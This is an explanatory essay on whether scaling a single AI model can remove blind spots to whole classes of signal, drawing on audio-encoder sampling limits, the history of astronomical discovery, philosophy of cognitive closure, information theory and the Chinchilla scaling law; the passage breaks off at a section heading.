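# Can a single general AI system stay blind to whole classes of signal however far it scales?

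## Why scale might not widen what a model can sense

General-purpose AI models learn patterns from very large collections of text, images and sound, and can then do many different jobs, from writing code to describing photographs. Much of their progress since 2020 has come from scaling, which means adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training data or computation while keeping the same basic design. Some people expect scaling to end in superintelligence, a system better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Whether such a system would also miss nothing depends on whether a larger model takes in new kinds of signal or only gets more out of the kinds it already receives.

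A signal class is a set of inputs that carry information in the same way, such as infrared light or shapes defined only by motion. A blind spot is a signal class on which a system does no better than guessing, or fails systematically, while doing well on others. People have a blind spot for infrared light, and sharper eyesight would not let them see it.

### The larger receiver

*Why the singularity won't be singular* (2025) argues that scaling an AI system cannot give it new kinds of perception. The blog post began as a comment on *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, Alex Komoroske's Techdirt essay about a few companies controlling the AI assistants most people use. It compares AI to an antenna, which responds to one kind of radiation. A bigger dish picks up fainter signals, but only of that same kind. On this view, a superintelligent system would be a bigger dish of the old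 type, "still totally blind to most of the universe".

This is one person's informal argument. The blogger concedes "I cannot do the math", and some of the physics is wrong. The post likens an AI system to an electron that ignores radio waves, but a metal antenna works because its electrons respond to them. The antenna comparison still raises a real question, though it combines three claims that need to be treated separately.

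The central claim is that scale adds no new kinds of input. The blogger also holds that any single system has blind spots it is "incapable of detecting internally", so that it will be confidently wrong exactly where it is blind. And the post recommends variety: many different systems working together should cover more than one large system can, much as radio astronomers combine dishes on different continents. (Kevin Kelly had made a similar case earlier on his blog The Technium, where he compared intelligences to ecosystems.)

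None of these claims implies the others. A model trained only on text may still have learned that bats call in ultrasound, so it can lack a signal and still contain a correct description of what it lacks. Using a variety of systems helps only if they differ at the point where the signal is lost. Judging these claims requires some idea of how a signal gets into a model.

### From sensor to output

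A sensor, such as a camera or microphone, records some part of the world. An encoder turns the recording into the numbers that the rest of the model works on. The network transforms those numbers layer by layer, and a last stage converts the result into text, a picture or sound. Written text needs no physical sensor, but software still converts it into tokens, which are chunks often several letters long, and the model receives each token as one unit.

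A model's architecture is its fixed design, which covers how input enters, which operations the model applies, and in what order. Most current general models use the transformer, a stack of layers in which each position in the input can draw on others. Training doesn't change the architecture, only the strengths of the connections inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, describes how early layers of an image model might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

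The South Korean company NAVER Cloud published the details of one such model in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026). The software first resamples the sound waveform to 16,000 measurements a second. It then calculates the energy in each of 128 frequency channels, taking a new 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds. An encoder network condenses the resulting table into 25 lists of numbers for each second of sound. For a video's soundtrack, a further step reduces those 25 to one. A still picture is allotted about 3,000 tokens and a 120-frame video about 11,000. Everything then passes, in one sequence with the text, through 36 transformer layers that represent each position as 4,096 numbers.

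Compression on this scale loses detail. To draw pictures, the model uses a second, coarser set of image tokens, which the NAVER team says bring "unavoidable information loss". When the team converted a picture of a bird into these tokens and back, the eye and the feather pattern changed. The team's decoder fills in fine texture by a partly random process, which can make a picture look complete but cannot recover the original feather pattern.

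Developers often use "encoder" only for a separate network with its own layers. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) uses the word this way when it calls a Google model that handles several kinds of input "encoder-free". The broader sense, any rule that turns pixels into numbers for the network, matters more here because any such rule can lose information. This includes simple rules like the one in *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), a document-reading model that maps each square of 16 by 16 pixels to one token in a single linear step.

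### What scaling changes

Developers usually scale a network by making it wider (larger layers), deeper (more layers in sequence), or both, and by training it on more data. More recently, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from further training after the main run and from extra computation when the model is used. Much of that computation goes into chain of thought, intermediate text that a model writes and reads back before it answers, which gives it more steps to work with. If NAVER doubled the number of layers in its model, or let it write ten times as much intermediate text, the software would still resample every sound to 16,000 measurements a second.

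Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in response to OpenAI's 2020 release of GPT-3, is a classic statement of the optimistic view of scaling. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor GPT-2, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had built that ability in. Branwen took this as evidence that the problems of simple neural networks "vanish" when the networks, their data and their computation become large enough. Results since then have mostly supported that view. But Branwen also attributed some of GPT-3's failures to its input. He complained that it had trained on "a single impoverished modality", text from the internet, and blamed part of its weakness at arithmetic on the way text was converted into tokens.

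Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, had used the telescope analogy some months before the blogger did, to make nearly the opposite point. In *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), Millidge compares a larger model to a larger telescope and longer training to a longer exposure, both of which resolve finer detail. Millidge traces this to the data, where a few broad regularities account for most of the variation in natural text or images and increasingly many others each account for less. Training picks up the broad ones first. On Millidge's account, a model ten times larger learns about ten times as many features, but each new one improves its predictions by less than the last. Millidge calls this picture "pretty uncertain", and its clean mathematical support comes from linear networks, which are much simpler than those in use.

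According to the follow-up, *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), scaling works only while nothing else is the bottleneck. The data must contain the structure to be learned, the architecture must be able to learn it, and the training objective must reward learning it. When all three hold, the model becomes "a compressed mirror of the dataset". Millidge's example of a poor objective is labelling words as nouns or verbs. A model can do that well while ignoring nearly everything else in a text, whereas predicting the next token makes almost any regularity useful.

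The two writers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Millidge's telescope is pointed at a dataset and the blogger's at the universe. A small optical telescope may miss both a faint galaxy and an infrared source. A wider mirror with the same camera will reveal the galaxy but not the infrared source. The blogger treats every gap in what a model can sense like the infrared source, while enthusiasts for scale tend to treat every gap like the faint galaxy. Someone has to find out which comparison fits each particular signal.

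### Four places to lose a signal

Bat calls illustrate the difference between a recording gap and an encoding gap. Sarkar, Miron and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Baseband* that these calls can reach 200 kHz. Digital audio can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so an ordinary recorder that takes 44,100 samples a second captures nothing above about 22 kHz, and no software can recover what is missing. A recorder that takes 250,000 samples a second captures frequencies up to 125 kHz, but most audio models first resample the file to 16 kHz. Any part of the call between 8 and 125 kHz is then in the file but not encoded.

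Fixing an encoding gap can take very little work. Sarkar and colleagues slowed the recordings down, which shifted the high frequencies into the range the encoders accept. Accuracy at telling ten bats apart then rose by roughly 4 to 15 percentage points for all nine encoders they compared. They did not change the encoders and trained only a simple classifier on top.

*SpectralBridge* (Polezhaev, Anjum and Gormish, 2026) provides a sharper test. The researchers used Audio Flamingo Next, an NVIDIA audio-language model that also discards everything above 8 kHz, and built pairs of clips that match below that frequency. Above it, one clip in each pair contains a target sound, such as a bell, a cymbal or an insect, and the other contains a different sound of equal energy. The unmodified model scored 51%, where guessing gives 50%, and extra training on the low band left it at 51%. The researchers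 then shifted the upper band down, passed it through the same unchanged encoder as a second stream, and trained a small add-on to use it. The score rose to 70%, and it fell back to 50% when they replaced the second stream with silence.

Two clips that differ only above 8 kHz reach the network as the same numbers, so a network of any size has no basis for telling them apart. This argument doesn't depend on an experiment, so it holds even if a short bout of extra training is a weak stand-in for a model a thousand times larger. It provides the mathematics the blogger could not supply, at least for signals lost before they reach the network.

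The guarantee is narrow, because real bells also ring below 8 kHz and a model can often recognise them from that part alone. In the bat experiment, encoders that kept only the low band still picked the right animal out of ten at least half the time. Polezhaev and colleagues point out that the gap therefore does not show up on ordinary benchmarks, since a model can score well on natural recordings without using the upper band.

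A model can also receive a signal intact and fail to use it. The signal may be not computable, meaning that the architecture cannot carry out the calculation that would extract it. For example, a model might be given a written list of swaps among five cups and have to work out where a ball under one of them ends up. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is right, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this in a single pass for lists of every length, even though its input contains the whole list. Or the signal may be not learned, meaning that the architecture could use it but training never led the model to do so. Go programs far stronger than any human have lost to amateurs because they misjudged groups of stones that close into a ring, even though their input included every stone on the board.

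Scale affects these cases differently. It cannot recover a signal that the sensor or encoder has dropped, as long as both stay the same. When the obstacle is computation, the effect depends largely on what grows, because a longer chain of thought adds steps but extra width does not. Millidge's account offers the most hope for failures of learning, provided the data includes some examples of the missing pattern, though these failures are also the hardest to predict.

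A wrong answer alone does not show where the signal was lost. *WoW-Bench* (2025) tests audio models on the calls of whales and other marine mammals. Models that take 16 kHz audio showed no sharp change in performance at any recording sampling rate, even though many dolphin whistles extend above 10 kHz. The researchers attribute this partly to many calls having their key components in the range the models receive, and partly to the models performing poorly even within that range. A missed whistle could therefore be an encoding failure, a learning failure, or both, and fixing one might not improve the score.

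### Models and systems

The blogger uses "a single system" sometimes to mean a bare model, which is the network alone, and sometimes to mean the network together with the tools, code, sensors and other models it can call on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with web access and other software.

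The distinction between a model and a system considerably weakens the argument from the larger receiver. A bare model that receives nothing above 8 kHz cannot detect sound there, but a system built around the same model could run a few lines of code on the original file to shift the upper band down, then process the audio again. The blogger partly concedes this, advising developers to stop enlarging models and teach them to find outside expertise, as a chief executive uses a calculator instead of doing long division. But nothing in the low-frequency sound indicates that there is anything above it, so the prompt to check has to come from the model's general knowledge, a fixed procedure or a person.

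### One gap, shared by everyone

For catastrophic risk, the worry is that a society relying on one system will miss whatever that system misses. Suppose hospitals, laboratories and border inspectors all use the same model to watch for a dangerous pathogen, and the evidence of it lies in a class of signal the model does not receive. They would all miss it, and no disagreement between them would raise the alarm. *Why the singularity won't be singular* compares this to planting only chestnut trees, which all die when the wrong blight comes along. Komoroske, writing for Techdirt about control rather than perception, similarly objected to centralised AI as a structure with "no mechanism for course correction".

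Buying models from several companies may not be enough to avoid a shared blind spot. NAVER's *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* and NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo Next come from companies on different continents, but both use sound encoders descended from Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, and both discard all sound above 8 kHz.

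## How people found signals they cannot sense

Astronomers have been building larger telescopes for four centuries and new kinds of telescopes for about the last hundred years. Their records show fairly well what they gained from each change, so we can check the comparison between an AI model and a radio dish against the history of real dishes.

### What a larger dish can do

A radio dish reflects incoming waves onto a receiver. A wider dish collects more energy, so it picks up fainter sources, and it can separate sources that lie closer together in the sky. The smallest angle it can resolve, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the diameter. For the 21-centimetre waves that hydrogen gas emits, a 25-metre dish resolves about half a degree, the width of the full Moon. A 50-metre dish resolves half that angle and collects four times the energy, because its area grows with the square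 of its diameter.

Neither effect changes the band of wavelengths the telescope receives, which depends on the receiver, how smooth the dish is compared with the wavelength, and what the atmosphere lets through. The atmosphere absorbs X-rays, so no telescope on the ground could have found X-ray stars, whatever its size. Astronomers found them with small detectors on rockets.

Several dishes spread over a continent can match the resolution of a single dish that wide, though they collect only the energy that falls on their own surfaces. *Why the singularity won't be singular* presents this as an argument for diversity, but the dishes differ only in location. They must all record the same wavelength at the same time, or astronomers cannot combine their signals.

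The blogger's mistake about electrons and radio waves comes from assuming that only a dipole can receive "dipolar radiation." A dipole is the simplest pattern of moving charge that can emit such a wave, but the wave's electric field pushes on any charge it meets. A plain wire can still pick up waves from a distant source whose charges move in a more complicated pattern, so the "higher rank antenna designs" the blogger imagines would mostly receive the same waves as existing antennas. The nearest real counterpart is orbital angular momentum, a twist that light can carry and that ordinary detectors do not measure. In *The Growth of Astrophysical Understanding* (2003), the infrared astronomer Martin Harwit listed it among the overlooked properties that might yield startling insights.

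The blogger is right about gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime that stretch and squeeze distances. Enlarging a radio dish could not have produced an instrument like LIGO, the American observatory that first detected such a wave in 2015. A single freely falling object moves with the wave and registers nothing, so a detector has to compare distances between separate objects. LIGO does this with laser light in two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. The first wave it detected changed the difference between the arms' lengths by a few thousandths of the width of a proton.

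### Counting the discoveries

In his book *Cosmic Discovery* (1981), Harwit tried to measure how much new instruments had mattered. He listed 43 cosmic phenomena, from stars and planets to the gamma-ray bursts reported in 1973, and traced how people had found each one. He chose them using symposium titles, chapter headings in elementary textbooks and the tables of a standard reference work, as he explained in a 1983 talk to radio astronomers, *Observational Discovery vs Theoretical Discovery*. He left out solar phenomena because the Sun is so bright that observing it poses quite different technical problems.

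Harwit reports in *Physicists and astronomy* that most astronomical discoveries made between 1954 and 1979 came within five years of the introduction of the technique they depended on, and that none came from instruments more than 25 years old.

New equipment either opened a new band or was much more powerful in an old one, and the phenomena on the list can be roughly divided between the two. Thirteen of them date from 1962 or later. Seven came from X-rays, gamma rays or infrared light, which astronomers had barely used before the Second World War. The other six came from radio waves, which astronomers had been receiving since the 1930s, and most required much finer resolution. Finding quasars, which are extremely bright and compact sources in distant galaxies, required finer angular resolution, while finding pulsars, which flash about once a second, required finer time resolution. This near-even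 split fits Harwit's remark in his talk that new wavelengths and expanded resolving power were "equally important".

The gains in power had to be enormous, though. *The Prospects of Large Surveys in Astronomy* (Harwit, 1997) gives a rule of thumb that new phenomena appear when a technique improves on the state of the art by a factor of a thousand or more. For example, some quasars contain blobs that seem to move faster than light, an illusion that arises when material travels almost straight at the observer at close to light speed. One-arcsecond resolution was enough to reveal quasars, but astronomers could see this motion only once they could resolve thousandths of an arcsecond.

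So greater power within a band can reveal things that nobody suspected, which the blogger's picture leaves out, but that does not mean it reveals new kinds of signal. In his last book, *Cosmic Messengers* (2021), Harwit separated phenomena, such as merging black holes, from the messengers that carry information about them, such as light, neutrinos and gravitational waves. Moran (2022) stresses that distinction in a review of the book, *Astronomy's upper bounds*. The faster-than-light blobs were a new phenomenon, but astronomers detected them through radio waves, a messenger they already used.

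Harwit also told his 1983 audience that the largest telescope of its day had produced virtually no discoveries, though he suspected this had to do with how astronomers used it. That would support the blogger's view, but Edwin Hubble used the largest telescopes in existence to find that the universe is expanding. *The Exploration of the Unknown*, by Wilkinson, Kellermann and colleagues, lists 17 key discoveries in radio astronomy, and the largest radio telescopes of their day dominate the list. One reason is that a radio telescope's sensitivity grows in proportion to its area, while an optical telescope's often grows only with the square root of its area. New wavelengths played a part in four of the 17 discoveries, and finer angular resolution in five. The list covers only metre and centimetre waves, so it shows that larger telescopes helped greatly once astronomers had begun observing in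 a new band.

At the 1983 meeting, the astronomer Jesse Greenstein called Harwit's choice of phenomena "pure fashion". Harwit largely agreed, since one sign of a discovery was that other astronomers changed fields to study it. Kenneth Kellermann suspected that looking at so short a period might by itself produce the pattern of quick discoveries. Harwit replied that the discoveries had fallen off well before the 25-year limit.

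### Estimating what remains

Harwit then estimated how many phenomena remained to be found, using the statistics of collecting baseball cards. A collector who keeps getting duplicates probably has most of the set. Harwit counted a phenomenon as a duplicate if astronomers had found it independently with two quite different kinds of instrument.

A simple version of the calculation assumes that discoveries fall on phenomena at random, with the same average number for each. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events, then gives the expected numbers of phenomena found never, once and twice. If people have found *a* phenomena once and *b* twice, they have missed about *a*²/(2*b*). If, for example, they had found 36 of the 43 once and seven twice, about 93 would remain, for a total of 136. Moving just three phenomena from the first group to the second cuts the total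 to about 97.

Harwit's own figures have moved about as much. Vanderburgh (2021), in *The cosmic toolkit for all possible observations*, reports that Harwit put the total at 130 in 1981 and at 90 forty years later, by which time he counted 60 phenomena as found. The share already discovered thus rose from a third to two thirds. In between, Harwit and the physicist Roger Hildebrand had put it at between a tenth and a third, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are there many more astronomical discoveries out there?*

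Opinions of the method vary. Moran thinks the discoveries since 1981 support a total of about 100. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* cites Harwit's work and argues that few new kinds of object remain to be observed. Vanderburgh finds the method's statistics problematic and its concepts vague. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt the numbers but expect many surprises.

The assumption of equal chances matters most for the question of blind spots. Estimating the fish in a lake by netting some, marking them and netting again reveals nothing about fish small enough to slip through the mesh. Similarly, a phenomenon that no existing instrument can register has no chance of turning up, so the duplicates contain no information about it. In 2003 Harwit limited his estimate to what photons, cosmic rays, neutrinos and captured material from space would eventually reveal. The figures therefore cannot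 settle whether people, or their machines, are "blind to most of the universe".

### Turning an unseen signal into a visible one

The astronomers in this history all had ordinary human senses. They could not see X-rays or feel radio waves, but they found out about both.

In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel was looking for a coloured filter that would let him observe the Sun safely. According to Astronomy's *Discovering the path to discovery* (2005), he used a prism to spread a sunbeam across a table in a dark room and laid thermometers with blackened bulbs along the colours. Red was the warmest. On a hunch he put a thermometer just beyond the red, where he could see no light, and it rose even higher. He had discovered infrared radiation, which he could detect because it heated the bulb and made the liquid expand, and he could read the height of the column in visible light.

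The neutrino passes through nearly everything, so at first nobody could detect it directly. Physicists inferred it from missing energy. In beta decay, a radioactive nucleus emits an electron and becomes the nucleus of another element. Both nuclei have fixed energies, so each electron should carry off the same amount, yet the electrons came out with every energy from almost zero up to a maximum. To test whether they all started at the maximum and lost energy on the way out, Charles Ellis and William Wooster enclosed a decaying sample in a device that measured all the heat it gave off. Any energy the electrons lost would have shown up as heat, but in 1927 Ellis and Wooster reported that the heat per decay matched the average electron energy, far below the maximum. Niels Bohr was willing to give up the exact conservation of energy. In a letter of December 1930, Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead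 that an unseen neutral particle was carrying away the missing energy.

In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that neutrinos would interact so rarely that nobody could expect to observe them. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected them (strictly, antineutrinos) in 1956, beside a nuclear reactor that sent trillions through each square centimetre of their detector every second. Very occasionally one struck a proton in the tank and produced a positron and a neutron. Each of these led to a flash in the surrounding liquid, the neutron's a few microseconds after the positron's, and light sensors recorded both.

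Astronomers also found evidence of gravitational waves indirectly, using a radio telescope. Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor used the Arecibo dish to time the pulses from a pulsar that orbits another star. The orbit was shrinking at the rate that general relativity predicts for a pair losing energy to gravitational waves. *The exploration of the unknown* (Kellermann, Cordes and colleagues, 2009) calls this the first experimental evidence for such radiation. Arecibo could not receive the waves themselves, so the evidence came from their effect on the timing of radio pulses that it could receive.

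All these discoveries depended on a chain of causes leading from the hidden signal to something a person could observe. What the person observed only had to differ depending on whether the signal was present. It didn't have to reproduce the signal in full, and Herschel discovered infrared without ever learning what it looks like. A signal that had no effect on anything observable could not be found this way.

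### Noticing that something is wrong

A causal chain is useful only if somebody notices an odd reading and has a reason to pursue it. People have often seen such a reading and not pursued it. In 1961 E. A. Ohm, an engineer at Bell Labs, calibrated a horn-shaped antenna and found about two degrees more noise than he could account for. At least part of it was the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. Two Soviet physicists who were looking for evidence of this radiation knew Ohm's paper, but Kellermann and colleagues write that they mistranslated it and concluded that the excess came from the atmosphere. Even earlier, Andrew McKellar had found that molecules in interstellar space were at 2.3 degrees above absolute zero, with no known source of heat, but nobody connected this to radiation from the early universe.

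Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson won a Nobel Prize for discovering the cosmic microwave background because they refused to leave the noise in their antenna unexplained. They knew in great detail how much noise their equipment should make. They took the antenna apart and looked for cracks and bird droppings. They did not know that theorists had predicted the radiation nearly twenty years before.

Jocelyn Bell discovered pulsars in 1967 in much the same way. She was a graduate student studying how compact radio sources twinkle, and she noticed what she called "bits of scruff" on miles of paper chart. Norris (2016), in *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data*, writes that the discovery needed an instrument that explored new territory, an observer who knew it well enough to tell interference from a signal, the habit of examining all the data by eye, and persistence. Fast equipment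 alone was not enough. Harwit mentioned in his 1983 talk that the astronomer Marshall Cohen had used suitable time resolution at Arecibo in the mid-1960s without seeing a pulsar. Charles Schisler, an Air Force officer at a missile-warning radar in Alaska, independently found ten pulsars. He had been a bomber pilot and knew celestial navigation, so when a signal came back every 23 hours and 56 minutes, he recognised that as the time the Earth takes to turn once relative to the stars.

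Expectations can also stop people from looking. In 1968 the American national radio observatory rejected a proposal to search for water in space because theory suggested the signal would be too weak. Another group soon found the signal with a much smaller dish, and it was remarkably strong. Fast radio bursts, flashes lasting a few thousandths of a second, went undiscovered until 2007 because nobody had searched at such short timescales, according to *Radio Stars in the Era of New Observatories* (2025).

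Norris worries that bigger surveys will make such oversights more common. He cites a count in which 10 of 17 major discoveries over about 60 years were unexpected. The survey he helped design was meant to detect some 70 million galaxies, far too many for anyone to look through, so astronomers would get answers only to questions they had thought to ask. Some processing choices would rule out discoveries altogether. Most of the survey's objects were expected to be less than an arcminute across, so it was tempting to discard the measurements that register anything larger, which would have made larger objects impossible to detect. Norris's remedy was to have machine-learning software search the data for outliers.

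This history counts against the blogger's claim that a single system cannot detect its own blind spots, because people found evidence of their own using the senses they already had. But they could also move the thermometer, take the antenna apart or build a tank beside a reactor. An audio model on its own, with an encoder that discards everything above 8 kHz, cannot run experiments like these.

### Whether some things stay out of reach

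Wilkinson and colleagues open their paper by quoting the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's suspicion that the universe is "queerer than we CAN suppose". Philosophers have argued for and against that idea. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to that property. Monkeys can presumably grasp much that rats cannot, and McGinn saw no reason to think humans are free of such limits.

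McGinn distinguished what a mind can perceive from what it can conceive, so infrared light is not a counterexample to his view. The two limits would be the same only in a mind whose every idea was a copy of some perception, and such a mind could never form the concept of an atom. The work of Herschel and Pauli shows that human minds can conceive of things they cannot perceive, and McGinn would have agreed.

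McGinn's own candidate for closure was whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness. He argued that we can't find it through introspection, which reveals experiences but not the brain, or by observing the brain, which reveals only physical facts from which we can infer only more physical facts. Pauli's reasoning fits this account fairly well, since he inferred another particle with familiar attributes such as spin and energy. But he proposed the neutrino to explain missing energy, and on McGinn's account brain measurements have no similar gap that would force anyone to propose the property. One objection is that people talk about their experiences, and talking is a physical event that a full theory of the brain has to explain. McGinn could answer that ordinary neuroscience will explain the talking and still leave consciousness unexplained, and the history of astronomy doesn't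 settle this disagreement.

The physicist David Deutsch rejects closure. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any being can. He starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that understanding is a computation the brain performs, so an alien or a machine could outdo humans only in speed and memory, both of which people can extend with tools.

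The argument's weak point is the step from running a program to finding it. Even if a brain could in principle follow an explanation, people might never think of it or get the evidence for it. Deutsch's view fits the episodes above, in which people with fixed senses discovered things far outside them. It also fits the long delays, because he claims only that the barriers are not permanent. But every episode is a success, and a signal that people could never discover would leave no episode to study. So the history can show that fixed senses don't confine a mind to what it senses, but not that people can discover every signal.

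Dark matter is still unidentified, but its gravity changes the visible motions of stars and galaxies, and this clear anomaly has given astronomers good reason to investigate it for decades. In 2003 Harwit noted that ordinary matter made up only about 4% of the universe's mass and energy, and that the nature of the rest, dark matter and dark energy, was essentially unknown. Moran's 2022 review of *Cosmic Messengers* still described the properties of both as unknown. If physicists find out what dark matter is, that will remove one candidate for closure, but continued failure could not prove that the answer is beyond them.

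## Information that never reaches the model

The matched clips in SpectralBridge were an extreme case because the encoder removed every difference between them. Usually the input still carries some information about the missing signal, and a theorem from information theory sets a limit in those cases too.

### The data-processing inequality

The theorem relies on two measures. The entropy of Y, written H(Y), is the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks, in bits. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, two fair coins have two, and a coin with heads on both sides has none. (In general, H(Y) is the average of −log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the probability of outcome y.) The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. The difference between them is the mutual information, the amount that X reveals about Y:

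I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Now let Y be some fact about the world, X everything a model receives, and Ŷ the model's output. If the model has no access to Y except through X, the data-processing inequality holds:

I(Ŷ;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

The output can carry no more information about the world than the input does. The input X and output Ŷ together carry at least as much information about Y as Ŷ does alone. But someone who already has X learns nothing more about Y by also seeing Ŷ, so the two together carry exactly I(X;Y), the information X carries alone.

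This argument doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but "everything a model receives" has to include its training data. A question about the boiling point of ethanol contains almost no information about the answer, so a model can answer it only because its training text contained that information. Training can't help in the same way with facts that change from case to case. It can teach a model what bells usually sound like, but the evidence that a particular clip contains a bell has to come from the clip.

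### A ceiling for every model

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses the inequality to set a ceiling on what a model can achieve at a given task. A task has a prompt X, a target output Y, and a latent context C, meaning whatever is relevant to Y but absent from X. The ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the prompt could remove:

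R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

It equals 1 when the prompt settles the answer and 0 when the prompt reveals nothing about it.

Majumdar's proof has three steps. The model computes its output from an internal representation T, so the output carries no more information about Y than T does. The model computes T from X, so T carries no more information about Y than X does. X is part of the pair (X, C), so it carries no more information about Y than the pair does. Dividing the bound from the first two steps by H(Y) gives the ceiling. The third step compares this ceiling with the one for a model that also receives the context, C.

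One can calculate the same ratio at any stage of processing. For the matched clips in SpectralBridge, it is 1 for the original sound file, which contains the upper band, and 0 for the encoder's output. For a signal that the sensor never recorded, it would be 0 at both stages.

The shortfall, 1 − R*, has two parts in Majumdar's account. One part is information that exists and that someone could in principle supply, such as further tests for a medical diagnosis. The other part has no fixed value for anyone to supply, as when the best ending for a story depends on who reads it. In symbols, with C split into resolvable context C_r and unresolvable context C_u:

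1 − R* = I(C_r;Y|X)/H(Y) + I(C_u;Y|X,C_r)/H(Y)

Majumdar proves that extra context of the first kind can raise the ceiling by at most the first term. "Resolvable" is used broadly here and includes an infrared source that a camera missed, because there is a fact about the source even if nobody has built an instrument that could record it.

A high ceiling also doesn't guarantee success. Majumdar acknowledges that a prompt may fully determine the answer even when no practical machine could compute it. No one can observe R* directly either, because it depends on the true probabilities. Majumdar offers benchmark scores as indirect evidence. The best models' scores have clustered well below full marks on most writing benchmarks, but near full marks on the maths benchmarks where they have clustered. Different ceilings would produce this pattern, but so would a weakness from training that all the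 models shared.

### Two bits and one sensor

Suppose the world consists of two fair coin tosses, A and B, and a sensor records only A. If the task is to report both tosses, H(Y) is two bits and the sensor supplies one bit, so R* is 0.5. A model can always get A right but has to guess B.

Now suppose the task is to report whether the tosses differ, an operation called exclusive-or. For either value of A, the answer depends entirely on B. Knowing A therefore reveals nothing about the answer, so R* is 0, and a model given only A has to guess, whatever its size.

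Real signals are rarely independent, so it helps to repeat the exercise with tosses that agree 90% of the time.

| Tosses | Task | H(Y) in bits | I(X;Y) in bits | R* | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Report both | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Independent | Do they differ? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Agree 90% of the time | Report both | 1.47 | 1 | 0.68 | 90% |
| Agree 90% of the time | Do they differ? | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 90% |

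In the third row, A predicts B fairly well. A larger model may get closer to such a ceiling by using fainter correlations, which is how scale can help with a signal that the sensor never recorded. The last row is more worrying, because a model that always answers "no" scores 90% with no information about any particular case and is wrong every time the tosses differ. Anyone who looked only at the average score would think it worked well.

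### The unseen signal in the scaling law

Developers usually judge scaling by a model's loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes, and in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model the team went on to build:

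L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, and A and B are unrelated to the coins. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. E, the irreducible term, does not shrink with either. The DeepMind team described it as the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of natural text.

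The team's original estimate of E was about 1.69, using natural logarithms. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the reported formula fitted them badly. The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected version is

L(N,D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

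*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) later found inconsistencies of up to 15.2% in the models' parameter counts, but these made no meaningful difference to the fit. Even when the researchers deliberately distorted every count by adding or subtracting a constant, E stayed between 1.565 and 1.897.

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97 when the terms are added before rounding. Multiplying both the parameters and the data by a hundred lowers the loss to about 1.85. That removes four fifths of the loss that scaling could ever remove, but leaves E unchanged at 1.82.

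The value of E depends on the choice of formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits a rival law, Farseer, whose floor is close to zero. The paper defends a low floor on the grounds that long passages in a dataset are mostly unique, so each has only one continuation. A floor justified this way seems to measure how well a model could memorise a dataset more than how well it could predict new text, since a passage that occurs once has one recorded continuation however many were possible.

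Whatever its size, the floor has a precise meaning. As Majumdar notes, the loss of any model is exactly H(Y|X) plus a penalty for the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Only the penalty depends on the model. And H(Y|X) itself divides in two:

H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,C) + I(C;Y|X)

The loss is a single number that adds together the uncertainty that would remain even with the full context and the information that the missing context would have supplied. The information in an unseen signal is part of the second quantity.

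Suppose two fair coins, A and B, are tossed. One model is trained to predict from A whether the two coins differ, and another is trained to predict from A the result of an unrelated coin toss. In both datasets, each of the four possible combinations of input and answer occurs a quarter of the time. Because the datasets are statistically identical, both models end up with a loss of one bit, and no analysis of the data could reveal which model is missing a signal and which is predicting pure chance.

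Irreducible loss is irreducible only for a given input, even when that input is ordinary text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relies on the fact that the entropy of the next token never rises as a model receives more of the preceding text, so a longer input can lower the irreducible loss.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and aleatoric uncertainty from chance, but statisticians disagree about which category an unseen signal belongs in. *JUCAL* (2026) classes missing measurements as aleatoric, because collecting more examples does not help with them. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025), which predicts the behaviour of Google's computing clusters, calls the extra error from unobserved features epistemic. Either way, the remedy is to measure more about each case.

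### Whether a system can tell

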